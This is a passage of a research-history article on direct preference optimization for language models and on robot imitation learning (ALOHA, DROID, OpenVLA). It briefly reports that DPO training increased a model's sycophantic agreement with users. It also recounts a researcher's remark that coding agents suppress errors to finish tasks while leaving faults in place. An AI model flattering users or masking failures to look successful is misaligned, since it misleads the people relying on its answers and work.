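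The third experiment tested dialogue, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations. GPT-4 compared each model's reply with the one people had preferred in the data. DPO was the only computationally practical method to improve on those replies, and it roughly matched a more computationally demanding method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The experiment included no proper comparison with PPO, because the one available PPO model did no better than the base Pythia model. The evidence for DPO over PPO in 2023 therefore came from two tasks and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

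### Who did what

Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell are equal first authors, with the more junior listed first. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Rafailov proposed the underlying kind of reward model in discussions with Mitchell, then derived the loss and proved its properties. Sharma started the discussion of alternatives to PPO, organized much of the project and led the sentiment and summarization experiments. Mitchell wrote the first implementation, trained the larger models and ran the human study. Finn, Christopher Manning and Stefano Ermon supervised the research, suggested ideas and experiments, and helped with the writing.

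Finn's early work on inverse reinforcement learning inferred rewards from behaviour, and DPO reads a reward out of a model's probabilities. Any direct line from one to the other is an inference, because the authors do not make this link themselves. The 2023 paper cites nothing by Finn. *From r to Q*, a 2024 follow-up by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues with Finn as senior author, recast DPO as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but they credited other researchers, including a group that included Ermon.

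There is better evidence that direct preference optimization drew on robotics research in a more general way. When it gives the formula for the best model, the 2023 paper cites a 2007 study of robot control and a 2019 paper co-written by Sergey Levine, Finn's doctoral adviser. Both are about weighted regression, the family of methods Sharma had proposed as an alternative to PPO.

### Longer answers and over-optimization

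Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO would suffer from over-optimization, a known problem in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second on its labels. As they optimized against the second model, the score from the first eventually fell. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but there is evidence that it has the same problem, much of it from the Stanford group itself.

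The most visible symptom was longer answers. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained with DPO exaggerated this difference and wrote answers about twice as long. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and repeated the DPO derivation, which added one term to the loss. At equal average length, the corrected models won nearly 20% more comparisons on dialogue and nearly 15% more on summaries.

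In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes with seven values of β. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately, and the length correction did not prevent the decline. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, held up better. Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking answer pairs predicted its win rate, so a developer has to test the model's answers to know when to stop training.

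Practitioners had also noticed that DPO often makes the preferred answers less probable, as in the last row of the table above. *From r to Q* argues that this is expected, because the reference model has usually just been trained on those answers, and any move away from it lowers their probability on average. But Rafailov and colleagues conceded that the lost probability goes to answers outside the data, which could cause over-fitting.

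Xu, Fu and colleagues centred their criticism on this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Their example has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third 0, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. A model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss perfectly, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO cannot produce this model, because its penalty applies to the answers the model writes. Real networks do not assign probabilities of exactly zero, but in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO still raised the probability of an answer missing from the data, from 0.11 to 0.23.

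### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO performed better on all of them. They first had to work out what makes PPO perform well, including large batches and a reference model that is gradually updated toward the model being trained. The PPO baselines of 2023 were therefore probably weaker than they could have been.

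*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods using the same base models and data. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. A company with the staff and hardware to run PPO well had reason to prefer it, but most others could accept these differences in exchange for a much simpler method. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and Finn's group called the choice between the two approaches largely an open, empirical question.

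Another doubt concerned the training data. By early 2024, many open models were trained first to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then with DPO on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues, including Mitchell and Finn, examined how much the second stage added. It often raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points, but imitating GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better for every base model they tried. The preference stage had mostly made up for the weaker GPT-3.5 answers used in the first stage, so some of DPO's apparent success in open models was due to GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues warned against extending this finding to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones.

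### Factuality and personalization

The group also used DPO to make models more factual. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs without human labels. They had a Llama model write several answers to each prompt, broke each answer into separate claims, and preferred the answer with the higher share of claims that Wikipedia supported. A second version, which needed no reference text, turned each claim into a question, asked the model 20 times, and treated agreement among the replies as a sign of truth. Compared with Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with ordinary RLHF, the best models made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions. *Mask-DPO* (2025), a finer-grained variant, later scored 77.5% on one measure of factuality, compared with 56.8% for the Stanford method.

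FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) combines DPO with meta-learning. Ordinary preference training averages over everyone's choices, but *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) treats each user as a separate task. The prompt contains a few of a user's past choices, and the model learns to predict that user's next one with a DPO or IPO loss. It was trained on more than a million synthetic preferences generated by language models playing invented people.

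In a test with 1,500 synthetic users, FSPO's answers beat those of its starting model, a standard Llama 3.2 chat model, 82.6% of the time. This rose to 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user, almost the same as the 90.9% it reached when given the true description. In a study with 50 real people, FSPO won 68% of comparisons with the Llama model and 72% with a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data without preferences. Neither comparison model had received preference training on the synthetic data. IPO alone scored 72.4% among the synthetic users, so some of FSPO's advantage with real people may have come from preference training rather than personalization.

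### From Zephyr to Olmo 3

Developers of open models quickly adopted DPO. Early adopters included Hugging Face, which used it for Zephyr β in October 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI, which used it for Tülu 2 a month later. In early 2024, Park and colleagues reported that nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used DPO. The Allen Institute later made it the second of three training stages for Tülu 3 (November 2024) and Olmo 3 (November 2025), after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

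*Olmo 3* (2025) is also a counterexample to Sharma's finding that imitating a strong teacher is enough. Its developers found that further imitation of a strong model, Qwen3-32B, made their own model worse. The same answers became useful again when they paired each with a much worse one and used DPO to train on the pairs. They call this delta learning, because the gap between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

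The results have been uneven. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo this. The delta-learning pairs contributed more to the increase than pairs judged by a GPT model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reported that training a small OLMo 2 model on answers from different pairs of models changed its average benchmark score by between −3.0 and +1.6 percentage points.

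Developers still use DPO to train new models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying it, with Olmo 3's preference data, to a model that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. At first, the model's accuracy fell below its pre-DPO level. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks, DPO improved the model's answers without harming its reasoning.

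The leading companies, though, have moved their main effort to reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), a researcher who worked on Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo, describes large-scale reinforcement learning as the centrepiece of post-training since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 in his talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. In 2026, developers typically train many specialist models, largely with reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce their abilities, a process called distillation. Lambert cites an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

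DPO was designed for cases where the only training signal is a fixed set of human choices. When a program can check a proof or run code, developers don't need to infer a reward from preferences, and a model can learn from as many of its own attempts as they can afford. In Lambert's account, DPO remains one of several options for the preference stage, which is now a smaller part of training.

### Rafailov and Sharma after Stanford

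Sharma went to Google DeepMind and kept working with Finn, and the two jointly supervised FSPO. Rafailov became a reinforcement learning researcher at Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded the start-up in February 2025.

In a talk at TED AI San Francisco in autumn 2025, reported by VentureBeat, Rafailov argued that larger models and more reinforcement learning would produce capable general agents but not general intelligence. He thought these agents would still be unable to learn from experience. A coding agent that has worked out how a program is built must work it out again the next day, so "every day is their first day of the job". He blamed the training objective, which rewards a model only for finishing its current task. Coding agents, for example, often wrap doubtful code in a command that suppresses errors, which completes the task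 but leaves the fault in place. Similarly, when a model solves a hard mathematics problem, training rewards the solution but discards any general idea the model found on the way.

His alternative was to give a model something like a graduate textbook, let it work through the chapters and exercises in order, and reward its progress instead of the number of problems solved. He called this meta-learning and said it was known to work at small scale. He thought it needed different data and objectives, but not a new architecture. "I believe that the first superintelligence will be a superhuman learner," he said, meaning a system that proposes theories, tests them and improves from the results.

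Rafailov's aim is close to that of Finn's thesis, although he mentions neither her nor MAML in VentureBeat's account. He offered no experiments or timetable. The history of MAML also gives some reason for caution, because networks trained with it mostly reused good features unless the tasks required them to change. Rafailov's proposal similarly depends on the tasks, since he wants training environments in which a model cannot succeed without learning.

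## Robot learning from demonstrations to general-purpose models

Robots remained the IRIS lab's main subject while some of its students worked on language models, and Rafailov and Sharma also contributed to its robotics projects. Much of this work uses imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates a task, usually by remote control, and a network learns to copy the recorded movements. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the network learns through ordinary supervised training to predict the person's next movement from the robot's camera and joint-sensor readings at each moment. Researchers call the resulting controller a policy.

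### Why small errors compound

A policy's movements determine what its cameras show next. If the gripper stops a few millimetres from where the demonstrator would have put it, the next image differs slightly from the training data. The next prediction is then a little worse, and the robot drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the standard result that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one early error can lead to mistakes at every later step.

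Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from its first error. Over 500 steps, it will get about 107 wrong on average, compared with 0.5 if errors didn't affect later steps. Over 1,000 steps, it will get about 368 wrong, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the number of mistakes.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learned policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the robot reaches, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. With DAgger, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task if the expert can recover quickly from the policy's errors. But the expert has to keep correcting a robot they aren't controlling, which is slow and awkward with remote-controlled arms.

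### ALOHA and action chunking

In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao, Kumar and colleagues tried to reduce compounding error without this extra labour. Tony Zhao was Finn's doctoral student, and Finn and Sergey Levine were the senior authors. Their system, ALOHA, has two small "leader" arms that a person moves by hand and two larger "follower" arms that copy the angle of every joint. The whole system, including four webcams and 3D-printed parts, cost less than $20,000, about as much as a single research arm. The follower arms are accurate only to 5–8 mm, so the policy has to use the camera images to correct their movements.

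ALOHA records and sends 50 movements a second. In a study with six people, slowing this to five a second made two delicate tasks take 62% longer. The high rate therefore helps the demonstrator, but it gives the policy more decisions to make: 500 in a ten-second task, if it chooses each movement separately. Zhao and colleagues' learning method, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), predicts a chunk of movements from each observation. With chunks of 100, the same task requires only five decisions. If the chance of error stayed at one in 1,000 per decision, the chance of finishing without an error would rise from 61% to 99.5%.

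That calculation overstates the benefit, because 100 movements are harder to predict than one and the robot would act for two seconds without using new images. ACT normally avoids acting without new images by predicting a new block at every step and averaging the overlapping predictions for each moment, so the count of five applies only to plain chunking. In simulation, plain chunking raised average success from 1% with single movements to 44% with blocks of 100. Longer blocks did slightly worse. Averaging added another 3.3 percentage points.

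Zhao and colleagues then tested ACT on six real tasks, with 25 attempts at each:

| Task | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Slot a battery into a remote control | 50 | 96% |
| Put a shoe on a model foot and fasten it | 50 | 92% |
| Open a zip-seal bag | 50 | 88% |
| Open the lid of a small cup | 50 | 84% |
| Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | 50 | 64% |
| Thread a Velcro cable tie | 100 | 20% |

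None of the earlier methods they tested completed any of these tasks, though on four of the six they tested only the strongest method. The demonstrations for each task totaled 10–20 minutes of movement. The abstract's "80-90% success" describes only the middle of this table. With the cable tie, the success rate roughly halved at each stage, partly because the black tie was hard to see against the black table in the camera images. Each policy learned only one task, which one person had demonstrated on one table.

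In *Mobile ALOHA*, Fu, Zhao and Finn (2024) put the arms on a wheeled base, with the operator strapped to it at the waist. The system cost $32,000. They trained it on 20 to 50 demonstrations per task, mixed with 825 from the fixed version. It wiped up spilled wine in 95% of attempts, compared with 50% without the older data, and called and entered a lift in 95%, compared with 0% without that data. It cooked a shrimp in two of five attempts.

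### Why chunking works

Another group published an idea similar to ACT's chunking at about the same time, in a method called Diffusion Policy. Nearly every large robot-policy project since then has used chunks, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). But the study, whose senior author is Levine, rejects the ALOHA paper's main explanation, that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions.

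Lazzati and colleagues compared chunking with a "delayed" policy, which chooses one movement at every step, as an ordinary policy does, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated household tasks, the ordinary single-step policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunking 89.2% and the delayed policy 94.0%. They say older observations help because the robot has had less time to drift when the camera records them, and because they make human pauses easier to copy. For example, a person opening a drawer often stops for a moment after gripping the handle. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot tell when to start pulling.

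The delay explained only part of chunking's advantage. On a harder simulated task, hanging a tool on a frame, the single-step policy scored 28.0%, the delayed policy 51.6% and the chunking policy 75.2%. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policy's score to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy learns to predict each movement from many different delays, and that using all of these predictions makes it more robust, much as averaging several models does. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a theoretical paper, supports the broader claim that chunking limits compounding error, which can otherwise grow exponentially. Zhao and colleagues were therefore right that chunking helps and partly right about why, since they had also mentioned pauses.

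### DROID: demonstrations from many places

A policy trained on one table often fails on another. To collect more varied data for *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) gave 13 institutions on three continents the same robot arm on a movable desk. Over a year, 50 people recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. The software suggested tasks at random and prompted the operators to move the cameras or change the lighting. Operators usually moved to a new scene after about 20 minutes. Alexander Khazatsky was another of Finn's doctoral students, and Levine and Finn were again the last two authors.

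Khazatsky and colleagues tested DROID on six tasks in labs, an office and a home kitchen. They trained one policy on local demonstrations alone, one on those plus DROID, and one on those plus Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of older robot datasets. The DROID policy's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than the next best in familiar conditions, and 17 points higher when they added distracting objects or changed the items. They also compared training on about 7,400 demonstrations from 20 scenes with training on the same number drawn from across the dataset. Policies trained on the more varied set did better in altered conditions, so the gain did not come from quantity alone.

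All of these policies had also trained on 50 to 150 demonstrations of the test task in the test location. The results therefore show that DROID makes a locally trained robot more robust, but not that a robot can work in a new building without local data. Khazatsky and colleagues list that as an open question.

### From vision-language models to OpenVLA

Even a large robot dataset contains few of the objects and ideas that appear on the internet. Google's *RT-2* (2023) addressed this by starting from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, and training it to output movements. The result is a vision-language-action model. According to Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026), the model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, then outputs a string of numbers that give the gripper's position,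 angle and opening. The robot moves a few inches, the model receives a new image, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times per task.

Google's training data for RT-2 included more than 130,000 demonstrations, recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. When asked, the robot could move a drink can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared in none of the demonstrations. The model had learned who she was from the internet and how to move a can from the demonstrations. Finn, who was then also working at Google, was one of RT-2's many authors, and her former student Tianhe Yu helped train and evaluate the models. RT-2 showed that language models could contribute more than Finn had expected, though its movements still came from robot data, consistent with her 2022 argument that text cannot teach motor skills.

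RT-2 was closed, so other researchers could not adapt it. *OpenVLA* (2024), by Moo Jin Kim, Karl Pertsch and colleagues, including Rafailov and Finn, provided an open alternative with 7 billion parameters. It combines two image encoders with Meta's Llama 2 language model. Each movement is described by seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position and angle and how far it is open. Kim and colleagues divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token, replacing the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. For example, if one number usually runs from −2 cm to +2 cm, each bin is about 0.16 mm wide and a movement of +1 cm falls in bin 192. The model learns to predict the seven tokens as it would predict the next words of a sentence.

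Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, using 64 graphics processors for two weeks. They compared it with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on about 350,000 demonstrations. Over 29 tasks on two kinds of robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher. Most of that lead came from a small robot arm called WidowX. On Google's own robot, the two models performed about equally, and RT-2-X was better with objects and concepts found only in internet data. RT-2-X's developers had continued to include internet data during robot training, which probably helped it retain that knowledge. Kim and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's advantage partly to a larger dataset and more careful data cleaning, so the result does not show that a smaller model is inherently better.

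OpenVLA's openness was probably as important as its scores. A lab could adapt it to a new task on one processor in 10 to 15 hours by training only 1.4% of its parameters, with nearly the same success rate as full fine-tuning (68.2% compared with 69.7%). *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that many later systems were built on it.

OpenVLA still usually succeeded in fewer than 90% of attempts, used a single image at a time, and produced about six movements a second, far below ALOHA's 50. Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly on narrow tasks that needed dexterity. OpenVLA's accuracy on the DROID data stayed low throughout, and Kim and colleagues removed that data for the last third of training. They suggested that such varied data might need a larger model or a larger share of the training mix. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, added action chunking and predicted the movements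 in parallel. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), these changes improved both speed and success.

### Physical Intelligence and the alumni's companies

Finn, Levine and several members of Google's robotics team brought this approach to Physical Intelligence, which they co-founded. Finn's CV lists her as a co-founder from 2024 to the present, and she is an author of the company's April 2026 model paper.

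*π0* (2024) describes the company's first model, which combines a vision-language model with chunking. A separate part of the network, called the action expert, generates a whole block of continuous movements instead of choosing tokens from 256 bins. It uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a plausible sequence. The company says this suits fast, dexterous work. The model's successor, π0.5, was meant for unfamiliar and cluttered places. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a "steerable" model, whose instructions can specify how to do a task as well as what to do. Its co-authors include Suraj Nair, whom the IRIS lab's alumni list still places at Toyota Research Institute.

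In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through a test version of its API. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model on the company's computers, and control their robots over the internet. The examples include a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody on board, and a robot that smooths parts for its own assembly after its makers had spent four days working with the API. Some users had trouble with their network connections. The company chose these examples, which do not show how often the robots fail.

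Lazzati and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 on simulated tasks and found that it worked as well with delayed single movements as with chunks. This result doesn't show how reliable the model is in a real home. The study is not fully independent either, because Levine co-founded the company and Kyle Stachowicz, the study's second author, is also an author of the π0.7 paper.

The company's description of its work suggests that generalization to new places is still limited. Its partners still record their own examples of each task and fine-tune a model on them, then use the robot's failures to decide which examples to add. That is close to what the lab did with ALOHA, though from a much better starting point. Reliability matters even more outside the lab, where jobs have many steps. A robot that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time finishes all ten only 35% of the time. Physical Intelligence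 had no revenue by late October, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited by Dina, while its rival Skild AI said in September that it was earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year.

The three lab alumni who founded their own companies had all led projects to collect robot demonstrations. Zhao led ALOHA, Khazatsky led DROID, and Ebert led Bridge Data, an earlier dataset whose successor supplied most of OpenVLA's test tasks.
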